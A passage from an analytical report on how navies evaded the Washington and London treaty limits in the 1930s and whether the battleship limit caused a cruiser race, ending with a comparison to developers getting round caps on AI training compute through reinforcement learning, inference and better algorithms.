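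Kato resigned in June. The Privy Council, a group of senior advisers to the emperor that reviewed treaties, questioned the government through the summer but gave way. The emperor ratified the treaty in early October. On 14 November a right-wing gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of his wounds the following August. Price writes that young naval officers assassinated the prime minister partly because of the treaty, but seems to confuse this attack with one in May 1932, when naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi.

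## Did competition shift again after 1930?

Competition shifted again after 1930, but no new outlet was as large as heavy cruisers had been in the 1920s. Navies built light cruisers as big as heavy ones, torpedo boats too small to fall under the treaty's limits, and auxiliary vessels that shipyards could convert into carriers. They also bought land-based naval aircraft.

Japan used all of these routes. Its 1931 building programme of 39 ships filled its allowance in each limited category and funded types the treaty did not cover. In October 1933 Papers Past's *Naval Armament* reported plans for a second programme of 25 ships under treaty limits, 11 ships outside them and eight air squadrons. The version the government submitted in 1934 had 48 ships, 26 of them torpedo boats, tenders, submarine chasers and other types nominally outside the limits.

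### Light cruisers of 10,000 tons

The London treaty barred Japan from beginning more heavy cruisers but still let it build light ones of up to 10,000 tons. In October 1931 Japan laid down the *Mogami*, the first of four light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre the category allowed. Earlier Japanese light cruisers had carried at most seven 5.5-inch guns.

A cruiser with fifteen smaller guns was not clearly weaker than a heavy cruiser with ten 8-inch guns. The smaller guns fired faster, so together they could fire between 3,000 and 4,500 pounds of shell in the time the 8-inch guns took to fire 2,500. The heavy cruiser still had longer range and was better at piercing armour.

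By November 1933, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Race*, the new ships were causing concern in London. Britain had been building light cruisers of about 7,000 tons with eight 6-inch guns, because it needed many ships and its total tonnage was fixed. It now designed the *Southampton* class, of 9,100 tons with twelve guns. Britain could complete 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, enough for thirteen ships of 7,000 tons but only ten of 9,100.

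The United States had room for about 70,000 tons of new light cruisers and used it for seven ships of the *Brooklyn* class, each of nearly 10,000 tons. American designers considered various numbers of guns before settling on fifteen to match the *Mogami*. Two more ships of a modified design followed.

| | *Mogami* class | *Southampton* class | *Brooklyn* class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ship laid down | October 1931 | October 1934 | March 1935 |
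| Declared standard displacement | 8,500 tons | 9,100 tons | About 9,700 tons |
| Main guns | Fifteen 6.1-inch | Twelve 6-inch | Fifteen 6-inch |
| Torpedo tubes | Twelve 24-inch | Six 21-inch | None |
| Designed speed | 37 knots | 32 knots | 32.5 knots |

By declared tonnage, the *Mogami* had 1.8 main guns per thousand tons, compared with 1.5 for the *Brooklyn* and 1.3 for the *Southampton*. When naval intelligence gave the Royal Navy's chief designer the Japanese figure in 1935, he replied that the Japanese must be either lying or building in cardboard. They had designed the ship for 9,500 tons, and her actual displacement was about 11,000, or 1.4 guns per thousand tons. As with the *Myoko* class, most of the apparent efficiency gain came from unreported weight.

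Even at that weight, the designers had attempted too much. They had welded the hulls and built the upper works of aluminium to save weight, but the welds cracked during gunnery trials and the ships were unstable. The navy added bulges along the sides, which slowed the ships by about 2 knots.

The *Southampton* and *Brooklyn* classes were lawful. The *Mogami* class had lawful guns, but its ships exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and Japan's false declaration of their displacement also hid tonnage from the category total. Japan declared the four ships at 8,500 tons each, which used 34,000 tons of its 100,450-ton allowance for light cruisers. At 11,000 tons each, they should have used 44,000, so Japan gained about 10,000 tons, roughly one extra cruiser.

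The designers had also left room to replace the five triple turrets with twin 8-inch turrets. The treaty did not forbid such a design, but fitting the guns while it was in force would have put Japan over its limit of twelve heavy cruisers. The navy began replacing the turrets in 1939, when no treaty bound it. The *Tone* and *Chikuma* also began as light cruisers, under the 1934 programme, and entered service with 8-inch guns. This gave Japan eighteen heavy cruisers, the number the London treaty had allowed the United States. The replacement is good evidence that the gun limit had mattered, since Japan gave up fifteen guns per ship for ten larger ones as soon as it was convenient.

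The new limit on total tonnage also meant that building bigger cruisers left a navy with fewer of them, whereas in the 1920s bigger cruisers had only cost more money. According to the publisher's summary of John Jordan's *Warships After London* (Seaforth, 2020), navies had to balance the size of each ship against overall numbers, and the limits on total tonnage often led to smaller designs. The *Southampton* and *Brooklyn* classes were exceptions, built larger because of the *Mogami*.

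### Torpedo boats under 600 tons

Japan's destroyer allowance of 105,500 tons was too small for its plans, but surface warships of up to 600 tons did not count toward any tonnage limit. The navy planned twenty *Chidori*-class torpedo boats, each with a standard displacement of 535 tons. Together they would have totaled 10,700 tons, about a tenth of the destroyer allowance.

The navy wanted each one to have about half the armament of its largest destroyers. The designers put three 5-inch guns in power-driven mountings and four torpedo tubes on that small hull, so weapons made up almost 23 per cent of the displacement. Trials in 1933 showed that the *Chidori* was about 90 tons overweight and too top-heavy. The navy fitted shallow bulges to the hulls and carried on.

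On 12 March 1934 her sister ship *Tomozuru* went out for a night torpedo exercise. The weather worsened and the commander called off the exercise before dawn, but the *Tomozuru* did not return. Searchers found her floating upside down that afternoon and rescued 13 of her 113 men.

The navy then checked the stability of every ship it had recently finished, was building or was designing. It rebuilt the *Chidori* class with smaller guns, half the torpedo tubes, a lower bridge and 60 to 90 tonnes of ballast. Speed fell from 30 knots to 28, and range at 14 knots fell from 3,000 nautical miles to 1,600. The rebuilt boats displaced 600 tons, exactly the limit of the exemption. The navy cancelled the sixteen it had not begun, so it built only four of these boats, totalling about 2,400 tons.

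The *Chidori* class used the exemption lawfully but did not work well. Its successors, the *Otori* class, were safer because they were larger, but they broke the limit. At 840 tons, with torpedo tubes and a speed of more than 30 knots, they no longer qualified for the exemption, and Japan should have counted the first of them as destroyers when they entered service in late 1936.

Britain, France and Italy also built small ships at or near 600 tons. Italy built the most, about thirty of its *Spica* class, even though the London totals for destroyers did not apply to Italy. The exemption therefore cannot fully explain why navies wanted these ships, which were also cheap and suited to coastal waters.

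### Tenders and liners that could become carriers

The 1930 treaty brought small carriers under its limits, but it still exempted oilers, tenders and other supply ships designed for no more than 20 knots. Japan's 1934 programme included two fast oilers, the *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, and two large seaplane tenders, the *Chitose* and *Chiyoda*. Their designers planned the hulls so that the navy could later add a hangar and flight deck. An earlier submarine tender, the *Taigei*, had a similar purpose.

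The navy eventually converted all five. The *Takasaki* became the carrier *Zuiho* in December 1940, and the others followed between January 1942 and early 1944. Each could carry about thirty aircraft. Together they displaced nearly 60,000 tons, more than two-thirds of Japan's old carrier allowance of 81,000 tons. In tonnage this was the largest of the evasions after 1930, but it came too late to affect the balance while the treaties were in force. The conversion work was also slower than planned. The navy had expected to convert the *Taigei* in about three months, but it took most of a year.

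The Washington treaty banned peacetime preparations on merchant ships "for the installation of warlike armaments" (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). It did not specify whether extra height for a hangar or space for aircraft lifts counted as such preparations. The ban also did not apply to naval tenders, so Japan could design those for conversion without breaking it.

Japan never tested the rule on its most important liners, the *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*. In the late 1930s the navy paid about 60 per cent of their cost in return for features that would make conversion easier, but work on both began in 1939, after the treaty had lapsed. Japan would have clearly breached the rule only if it had given a ship such features before the end of 1936. The two liners became the carriers *Junyo* and *Hiyo* in 1942, at about 24,000 tons each.

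### Naval aircraft on land

No naval treaty limited land-based aircraft. Japan's naval staff had a use for them because bombers based on Pacific islands could help wear down an American fleet on its way west. In 1933 Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, then head of the technical division of the navy's aviation bureau, persuaded the staff to develop a long-range land-based aircraft to supplement the carriers, according to AirVectors. The resulting bomber, the Mitsubishi G3M, first flew in July 1935. Mitsubishi and its partners eventually built 1,048.

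The 1931 programme provided for fourteen naval air groups and the 1934 programme for eight more. Aviation was the one field with no limits at all, yet the 1934 programme set aside only 33 million yen for it and about 432 million for ships, which gave aviation 7 per cent of the combined sum.

This effort began before the London treaty. Japan made a plan for seventeen shore-based units in 1926 and completed it in 1931, according to an account of Japanese naval aviation on DVIDS, the American military's media service. The limit on carriers probably made long-range aircraft more attractive, but Japan would have wanted them anyway as engines and airframes improved. The aircraft had an effect far greater than their share of the budget. On 10 December 1941, Japan's land-based naval bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battle cruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Britain had designed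 the *Prince of Wales* to the 35,000-ton treaty limit.

### The limits that held

The limit on heavy cruisers held for as long as the treaty lasted, a real change from the building of the 1920s. Britain kept to fifteen and never built another. The United States stopped at eighteen and laid down the last, the *Wichita*, in October 1935. Japan had twelve when the treaty expired, although eight of them displaced far more than 10,000 tons.

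The three largest navies also kept to the battleship holiday. Britain laid down its next two battleships, the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the holiday ended. Japan had reduced its capital ships from ten to nine by turning the battle cruiser *Hiei* into a training ship. According to Osprey Publishing, the navy had to pause her reconstruction after the London conference and change the plans. The navy removed her side armour, some of her boilers and a quarter of her main guns, but it kept the hull and restored her to full strength after Japan left the treaties.

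Naval Gazing argues that the limits restrained even the navies that cheated. A navy that had to pass off its ship as a 10,000-ton cruiser might build it at 12,000 tons, but could hardly build it at 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. The known cruisers fit this argument. Japan's *Myoko*, *Takao* and *Mogami* classes exceeded the limit by 10 to 15 per cent, but none of these ships carried a gun above 8 inches.

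### How the treaty system ended

The London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines were due to expire on 31 December 1936. The Washington treaty would continue past that date unless a power gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so both sets of limits ended on 31 December 1936. Senior officers in Tokyo sent the news of Japan's notice by wireless to every squadron and naval base, and the Waikato Times article *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported "great rejoicings".

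Japan officially gave notice because it wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels", as Saito told Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, but that the existing ones had served all their signatories. In London, *The Times* called Japan's notice grave even though everyone had foreseen it, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*.

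The powers met again in London from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936 (U.S. State Department, *London Naval Conference, 1935*). According to Naval Gazing, Japan proposed abolishing battleships and carriers, with full equality in everything else. Britain and the United States would not change the ratio, and the Japanese delegation left. Without Japan, the others gave up on limiting total tonnage.

The United States, France and the British Commonwealth signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains only qualitative limits. The signatories agreed to begin no heavy cruisers, and no light cruisers above 8,000 tons, before 1943. They also banned new capital ships below 17,500 tons, apart from small coastal types of up to 8,000 tons. The signatories therefore could not build a cruiser or battleship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, which stopped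 them from calling a large cruiser a small battleship. The new definition of a carrier included ships without a flight deck if their main purpose was to operate aircraft. It would have applied to Japanese seaplane tenders like the *Chitose*, but Japan had withdrawn and was not bound by the treaty.

The signatories could build as many ships as they liked, but each had to announce its building programme to the others every year. At least four months before laying down a ship, it also had to report the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed and armament. In 1930 the powers had required notice only after work began. A signatory whose security was threatened by any country's cruiser building could notify the others and return to building cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and the others could then do the same.

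Britain designed its *Fiji* class to the new limit, with the same twelve 6-inch guns as the *Southampton* on 8,000 tons instead of 9,100. The first ships displaced about 8,500 tons, so about half of the apparent saving was real. Japan refused to join the exchange of information. The Japanese navy said that it did not seek equal numbers and that publishing its plans would harm national defence, according to a 1936 telegram published by the U.S. State Department. In November 1937 Japan secretly laid down the battleship *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons. The 6.1-inch turrets removed from the *Mogami* class became secondary armament for *Yamato* and her sister ship. In June 1938 the three signatories raised their own battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

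Substitution alone does not explain this collapse. Japan gained more than its rivals from the uncounted ships and false tonnages, yet it was Japan that left. The United States and Britain suspected that the *Mogami* was overweight, answered with ships inside their own allowances, and still wanted to renew the limits. Japanese officials had also settled their public case when the preliminary talks in London had barely begun. *The Method and Main Points of Enlightening Public Opinion* (1934), a plan dated 12 October, set out how to persuade the public that every country had a right to sufficient forces and that Japan wanted only reductions.

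Japan's decision to leave the treaty system was political, and much of its background was unrelated to ship design. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933. Its navy minister had forced many of the admirals who supported the treaties to retire. In March 1934 Congress authorised the American navy to build up to its treaty limits, which would reduce Japan's strength relative to America's toward the agreed ratio. European rearmament would also have strained the limits. In 1935 Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of the size of its own, after Germany had begun building submarines that the 1919 peace treaty forbade.

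The success of the 1930 limits probably made the Japanese navy more eager to leave the treaty system. It could no longer use heavy cruisers to make up for its shortfall in battleships, and its substitutes were four small torpedo boats, some overweight light cruisers and a set of tenders that would not be converted into carriers for years.

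## Did the battleship limit cause the cruiser race, and did it still reduce armament overall?

The move toward large cruisers had already begun before the battleship limit, but the limit gave Japan a strong reason to build them, and the 10,000-ton ceiling on cruisers made them the standard type in every major navy. By most ways of counting, the three largest navies still gave up more tonnage in battleships than they gained in heavy cruisers. Historians dispute these points mainly because they disagree about what the navies would have built without a treaty.

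### The case that the treaty redirected competition

Writers on arms control often treat the heavy cruisers as a standard example of substitution. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, Costlow (2022) argues that agreements rarely end competition between states and usually move it to weapons the agreement leaves out. He quotes the British naval historian Stephen Roskill, who wrote that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of one class of ship. He also cites Asada as saying that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

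Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute, similarly argues in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the limits moved naval building into heavy cruisers and submarines, and that the ten-year battleship holiday was therefore "a fiction". This overstates the case because the three largest navies kept to the holiday, apart from the two new ships the treaty allowed Britain.

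Asada gives the best evidence for substitution in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). By 1923 the Japanese navy expected the United States to call a second conference, this time on auxiliary ships. The Naval General Staff wanted to finish its current auxiliary programme, due for completion in fiscal 1928, by the time that conference met, so it pressed the government to build faster. At Geneva in 1927, the Japanese delegates proposed that each navy's limit should start from its existing ships plus those its government had authorised. The treaty had therefore given Japan reason to build cruisers both to make up for the battleships it could not have and to strengthen its claim when the powers came to limit cruisers too.

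In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) thought that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, but remove certain weapons from a competition and so send it "into other channels". In his view, states that limit the number of their weapons compete by improving them, while states that limit new designs compete by building more of the old ones.

Huntington considered a race in numbers more dangerous than a race in quality because it takes a growing share of a country's money and people, and governments stir up hostility toward the rival to justify the sacrifice. A race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones, which need not raise spending. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903-04 to £32.2 million in 1908-09, just as Britain was introducing the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Each new design also gives the weaker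 side a chance to catch up, so neither side is likely to build a lasting lead.

The Washington treaty limited cruisers' size and guns but not their numbers. By Huntington's reasoning, it should have pushed navies toward a race in numbers, which he considered more dangerous than a race in quality. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor added a table, drawing on the judgments of Charles Fairbanks and others, that classes the Anglo-American race of 1922-1930 as one in numbers. That fits the diplomats' arguments over 15, 18 or 23 heavy cruisers, but naval architects were also working hard to improve each ship. Huntington's distinction is hard to apply when a navy replaces a 5,000-ton cruiser with a 10,000-ton one, because the new ship is a better weapon and also doubles the tonnage.

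### The case that large cruisers were coming anyway

Britain began the *Hawkins* class during the war, American officers were sketching 10,000-ton cruisers by about 1920, and Japan approved the *Furutaka* design three months before the conference opened. The battleship limit cannot have caused these decisions, because they came before it. The Pacific navies also had lasting reasons to want large ships that could carry plenty of fuel.

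Much of the building also replaced Britain's wartime cruisers, which were wearing out. The historian Roger Dingman notes in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that in the years after the treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Britain had so many old ships and such long trade routes that it would have needed new cruisers under any treaty.

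The French and Italian programs suggest that a navy could want 10,000-ton cruisers without needing a substitute for forbidden battleships. The treaty let both countries begin new battleships in 1927 and 1929, but neither had done so when the London conference met, so the battleship limit was not what stopped them. Yet they laid down eleven heavy cruisers by April 1930. They were partly responding to each other and to the British and Japanese ships, so their programs do not show what would have happened without the treaty.

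The United States fits the substitution argument even less well. It gave up more battleship tonnage than any other country, so if the effort had simply moved into cruisers, it should have built them early and in large numbers, but it was the last of the five to start. Dingman reports that in 1925 Edward Eberle, the navy's senior officer, asked for modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation and 10,000-ton cruisers, partly to make up for the freeze on Pacific bases. President Coolidge told the navy to choose its priorities and cut its request. Congress had authorised eight cruisers but at first funded only two.

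According to a 1991 article by Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the Naval Academy, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction by 1927, while the United States had 155,000. Japan also had 72 destroyers built since the war, compared with twelve for the United States. Most of the money that Americans saved on battleships evidently went outside the navy.

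A further difficulty is Costlow's own first lesson, that arms control usually confirms cuts that governments have already decided to make. In 1919 the British government had told its forces to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years, and Congress wanted to balance the budget. Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister, admitted that there was "no chance" of building the eight battleships and eight battle cruisers in his plan. If governments were going to cancel the battleships anyway, the treaty freed little money for cruisers.

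In Japan, at least, the claim that the battleship limit caused the cruiser race is compatible with the claim that it reduced armament overall. Kato Tomosaburo gave up battleships that the country could not afford, but the admirals who opposed him still believed they needed a fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as the American one. They chose heavy cruisers as part of the solution to the military problem the treaty left them with, not because it had freed battleship money for them to spend.

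In his review of the debate in Goldstein and Maurer, Maurer finds "considerable merit" in the argument that the treaty redirected competition. He points out that Britain conceded equality in battleships while hoping to keep its overall lead through cruisers. In December 1921, while the conference was still in session, the Admiralty wanted more than twice as many cruisers as the United States. This evidence supports both sides of the debate, because the British wanted a large cruiser force to protect their trade regardless of any battleship limit, but a lead in cruisers became more valuable once they had given up their lead in battleships.

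### What the navies would have built without a treaty

Measuring the treaty's effect means comparing the auxiliary ships that navies built after 1922 with those they would have built if the conference had failed. What they would have built cannot be observed, and the best evidence for it comes from governments' plans before the conference, admirals' requests afterwards and naval budgets.

Maurer thinks a battleship race was a real possibility. By early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided that it had to build to keep up with the Americans and Japanese, and it expected to order at least eight capital ships and perhaps twelve. The Admiralty forecast that by 1928 Britain would have thirteen capital ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the United States would have 24 modern ones, and Japan would have finished its programme of sixteen. The next British ships would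 have displaced 48,000 tons.

Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks*, a 1987 study of arms control, that domestic politics ruled out spending on that scale and that the treaty may have been "irrelevant". Maurer calls this too deterministic. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had failed twice in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the United States. Most well-informed people in 1921 expected any agreement to let the Americans finish the ships Congress had authorised in 1916. President Harding told a journalist that if the other powers refused his terms, "it's a race". Delay would also have made the ships harder to give up. Maurer estimates that the United States could have finished three more battleships within eighteen months, and that after another year of work seven other capital ships would have been more than half complete.

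Hoffman gives more weight to what legislators had already done. Congress had rejected President Wilson's request in 1919 to double the 1916 programme, slowed work on that programme and paid for too few sailors to man the existing fleet. The British Cabinet decided in August 1919 to stop all warship construction in progress. Hoffman concludes that the American and British navies would have been no larger without the treaties.

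The most likely outcome lies between these two accounts. Congress would probably have paid to finish several nearly complete ships, and Britain and Japan would then have found it hard not to build ships of their own. But Harding's remark is weak evidence that Congress would have paid for a long race. He made it while preparing an offer meant to win over opponents of naval spending, and threatening a race was useful to him whether or not he could carry out the threat.

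The treaty's effect on cruisers is even harder to judge. Without it, a battleship race would have used money, steel and shipyard space that navies later put into cruisers, so they might have built fewer cruisers. But larger battle fleets would have needed more cruisers as scouts, and without the 10,000-ton ceiling some navy might well have built cruisers of 12,000 or 15,000 tons. The treaty probably increased the number of large cruisers and limited their size.

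The American navy's later requests suggest that its admirals would have preferred battleships. According to Hoffman, in the 1920s the General Board ranked modernising old battleships first and building new carriers last. From 1934, as the limits neared their end, the navy consistently asked for more battleships than carriers. Some competition in battleships also continued under the treaty, as the United States and Japan extensively rebuilt their old ones within its rules. Britain did less rebuilding, and by the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's. British officials complained that the Americans were breaking the rules on modernisation.

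Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow, while the American and British governments were already cutting theirs before the treaty. The treaty therefore probably saved Japan the most, relative to what each country would otherwise have spent.

Hoffman reports that American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level after the treaty. Because 1918 was a war year, much of that fall must have come from sending sailors home and ending wartime contracts. Spending then stayed near the lower level until 1934, despite the money Congress voted for heavy cruisers, and this is better evidence of the treaty's effect. Dingman writes that historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending. Working out how much of the saving went into cruisers would require yearly budgets that separate new auxiliary ships from battleship repairs, pay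 and fuel.

### How much of the saving the cruisers used up

Measured roughly by tonnage, heavy cruisers offset about a quarter of the reduction in capital ships. Krepon puts the capital ships that the three largest powers gave up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, or 1,777,000 in all. The London treaty of 1930 allowed the same three powers 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, which is 24 per cent of that total.

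The most serious fault in this calculation is that the larger figure includes many old ships that the navies would soon have retired. The first proposal, which Hughes presented in his opening speech, covered 1,878,000 tons, of which about 799,000 were old battleships and 1,079,000 were new ships, either unfinished or not yet begun. Later bargaining let Japan finish one of the new ships and the United States two, and let Britain build two of 35,000 tons. Subtracting these five ships leaves about 910,000 tons of new capital ships that the three powers gave up.

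The cruiser figure is too high for a different reason. It is the ceiling set by the 1930 treaty, and the United States had laid down only ten of the eighteen heavy cruisers the treaty allowed it. By April 1930 the three powers had laid down heavy cruisers with a combined nominal displacement of about 355,000 tons.

The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The last row covers the case where legislatures would have cancelled half of the new capital ships even without a treaty.

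| Capital ships given up because of the treaty | Heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 (435,200 tons) | Heavy cruisers laid down by April 1930 (about 355,000 tons) |
|---|---|---|
| All ships in Krepon's total (1,777,000 tons) | 24% | 20% |
| New ships only (about 910,000 tons) | 48% | 39% |
| Half of the new ships (about 455,000 tons) | 96% | 78% |

All of these percentages assume that the navies built every heavy cruiser because of the treaty. If they would have built half of them anyway, each percentage falls by half. Including France and Italy, which the table leaves out, would have the opposite effect, because they laid down about 110,000 tons of heavy cruisers and had given up few battleships. The table also leaves out eight Japanese capital ships that existed only as plans, and the hulls that the United States and Japan converted into carriers.

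Tonnage is also a poor guide to cost. In 1929 Congress allowed up to 17 million dollars for each 10,000-ton cruiser, or 1,700 dollars a ton. The carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which began as battle cruisers, cost more than 40 million dollars each and displaced nearly 36,000 tons, or at least 1,100 dollars a ton. The comparison is rough, because these ships were finished as carriers rather than capital ships and the cruiser figure was a maximum. But if a ton of cruiser cost about 50 per cent more than a ton of capital ship, the 39 per cent in the table would be nearer 60 per cent when measured in money.

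The treaty looks better when running costs are counted. Scrapping an old battleship saved money on crew, fuel and repairs, though not on construction. In 1919 Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, estimated that a Pacific fleet with sixteen capital ships would cost £14 million a year to operate, more than the price of six County-class cruisers.

Fighting power is even harder to compare. Three or four heavy cruisers displaced as much as one battleship and could patrol more trade routes at once. They could not safely have fought a battleship in daylight, though their torpedoes might have been effective at night. The Japanese wanted heavy cruisers to fight beside their battleships, so cruisers were a closer substitute for battleships for them than for the British.

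Heavy cruisers probably used up between a fifth and a half of the tonnage that the three powers saved, and perhaps a larger share of the money. The saving would disappear only if legislatures had been about to cancel most of the battleships and the treaty had caused nearly all of the cruisers. Hoffman's evidence gives some support to the first condition, but the early designs, the worn-out British ships and the French and Italian programmes are evidence against the second. Maurer similarly judges the cruiser race "much less expensive and provocative" than the battleship race would have been.

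Maurer also rejects the idea that the powers gave up only what they no longer wanted. Huntington thought the treaty succeeded partly because many people, especially in the United States, believed the battleship was past its peak. But governments that wanted an easy bargain would have scrapped their old battleships and kept the new ones. In 1922 they did nearly the opposite, which annoyed admirals who wanted ships designed with the lessons of the war. More than half of the tonnage that Hughes first proposed to scrap was new.

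### Whether the shift made war more likely

The cruiser race harmed relations between Britain and the United States, but the two governments settled the dispute in 1930. Maurer argues that a battleship race would have been more dangerous, because both countries remembered how the Anglo-German naval race had damaged relations before 1914. In his view, the Washington conference prevented the beginnings of a cold war between the two countries.

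The historian Corelli Barnett disagreed, calling the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He thought Britain would have been safer if the conference had failed, because Britain could then have built more ships and renewed its alliance with Japan, which it gave up in 1921 to satisfy the Americans. But Britain would have had to pay for as many as twelve new capital ships and accept worse relations with the United States, the country most able to outbuild it. That would have been a lot to accept for an alliance with Japan, whose expansion in China Britain might not have been able to restrain.

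In Japan the treaty strengthened the officers who expected war with the United States. On the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, Kato Kanji, then a naval adviser at the conference, shouted that for him war with America had begun. A year later, Japan's new defence policy named the United States as the main potential enemy of both the army and the navy and called a clash inevitable. The Naval Academy cut its 1922 intake to less than a fifth of the previous year's. Asada notes that three of the young officers involved in the May 1932 attacks, in which naval officers killed Prime Minister Inukai, came from the classes most affected by this cut.

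These men resented the battleship ratio and the cuts to the navy, rather than the freedom to build cruisers. Limiting cruisers at the same ratio in 1922 would probably have angered them even more, as the London treaty did in 1930. Their anger had little to do with the actual balance of ships. Hoffman calculates that without an agreement Japan would have had only 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength. In 1928 a committee of the Japanese navy called the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" and saw no dispute with the United States serious enough to cause a war. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, however, the navy's leaders did not recognise how much the limits helped Japan, and wanted an arms race.

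Costlow makes a different argument about war, that the treaties weakened deterrence. Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap, and British politicians who hoped for further reductions were reluctant to build even what the treaties allowed. Japan therefore had a chance to attack before its rivals caught up. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan might then have to surrender without a fight.

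But the United States spent most of these years below its limits, which weakens the claim that the limits held it back. Stimson later blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for the lack of building. Krepon notes that even in 1936, American plans did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942. Costlow could argue, plausibly, that the hope of further agreements discouraged building even where the treaties allowed it, but this effect is hard to separate from those of the Depression and the public's wish to stay out of foreign conflicts. Hoffman thinks the London limits helped the United States, because without them Japan would have gone on building faster.

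Huntington's list of arms races includes two between Japan and the United States, from 1916 to 1922 and from 1934 to 1941. He lists none between them for the years when Japan built its heavy cruisers. That probably understates the competition, given how Japan's navy intended to use those ships. But the American ships that Japan's leaders feared most in 1941 were part of a building programme that he dates from 1939, more than two years after the treaty limits expired.

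## Would better algorithms offset a limit on AI training compute?

Better algorithms would probably let developers under a strict compute cap match today's best AI models within a few years. How many years depends on whether algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, and a cap might slow them because researchers need compute to test new methods. A cap on the size of each training run would leave most of that research compute available, while a cap on a developer's chips could take much of it away.

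### Better methods and uncapped inputs

A developer under a cap on training compute could look for better methods, much as naval architects found ways to get more from each ton. It could also spend more on inputs that didn't count toward the cap, as navies did when they built cruisers. The nearest equivalent of a cruiser is inference compute, the operations a model performs when people use it.

Governments can deal with an uncounted input by starting to count it, as three powers did with heavy cruisers in 1930. Better algorithms are harder to limit, because a cap on training operations does not restrict how much developers learn to get out of each operation.

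This comparison is an inference from the two histories, and researchers on AI governance do not seem to have made it. The closest published comparison is a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. One contributor suggests that the interwar American navy might be an example of a technology catching up after a pause, but that the other great powers' navies are not. The discussion covers what happens after a limit ends, not where competition goes while the limit lasts.

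A cap on training operations would not limit inference, which can also use a great deal of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that answering one request takes far less compute than training, but that all the requests to a popular model together can take several orders of magnitude more. Developers can also use more compute on a hard problem by letting the model work through it at length before it answers.

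Some training could escape a cap too, depending on how the rule defined training compute. According to the same article, most estimates count only the final pretraining run, when a model learns general knowledge from a large body of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later stages. If a cap covered only pretraining, developers could use as much compute as they liked for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The Washington treaty left a similar gap by excluding fuel from standard displacement.

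Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning and create new safety risks.

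Developers have moved in this direction without any cap. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, cites an index that combines scores from many tests. The best models' rate of improvement on that index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length and rely on large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, and the blogger nostalgebraist suspects the same cause. A cap on pretraining would therefore add to a shift already under way, and it would be hard to tell how much of the later shift the cap had caused, just as historians find it hard to tell how far the Washington treaty caused the building of large cruisers.

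### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year. The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI. Ho's team found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

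Naval architects never came close to this rate of improvement. Britain's *Fiji* class carried the same twelve guns as the *Southampton* on about 7 per cent less weight, after several more years of design. A ton of cruiser provided roughly as much fighting power at the end of the treaty period as in the middle, so a tonnage limit kept most of its effect. At the 2024 study's rate, a limit on training operations would lose two-thirds of its effect in a year.

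A later study used a broader measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

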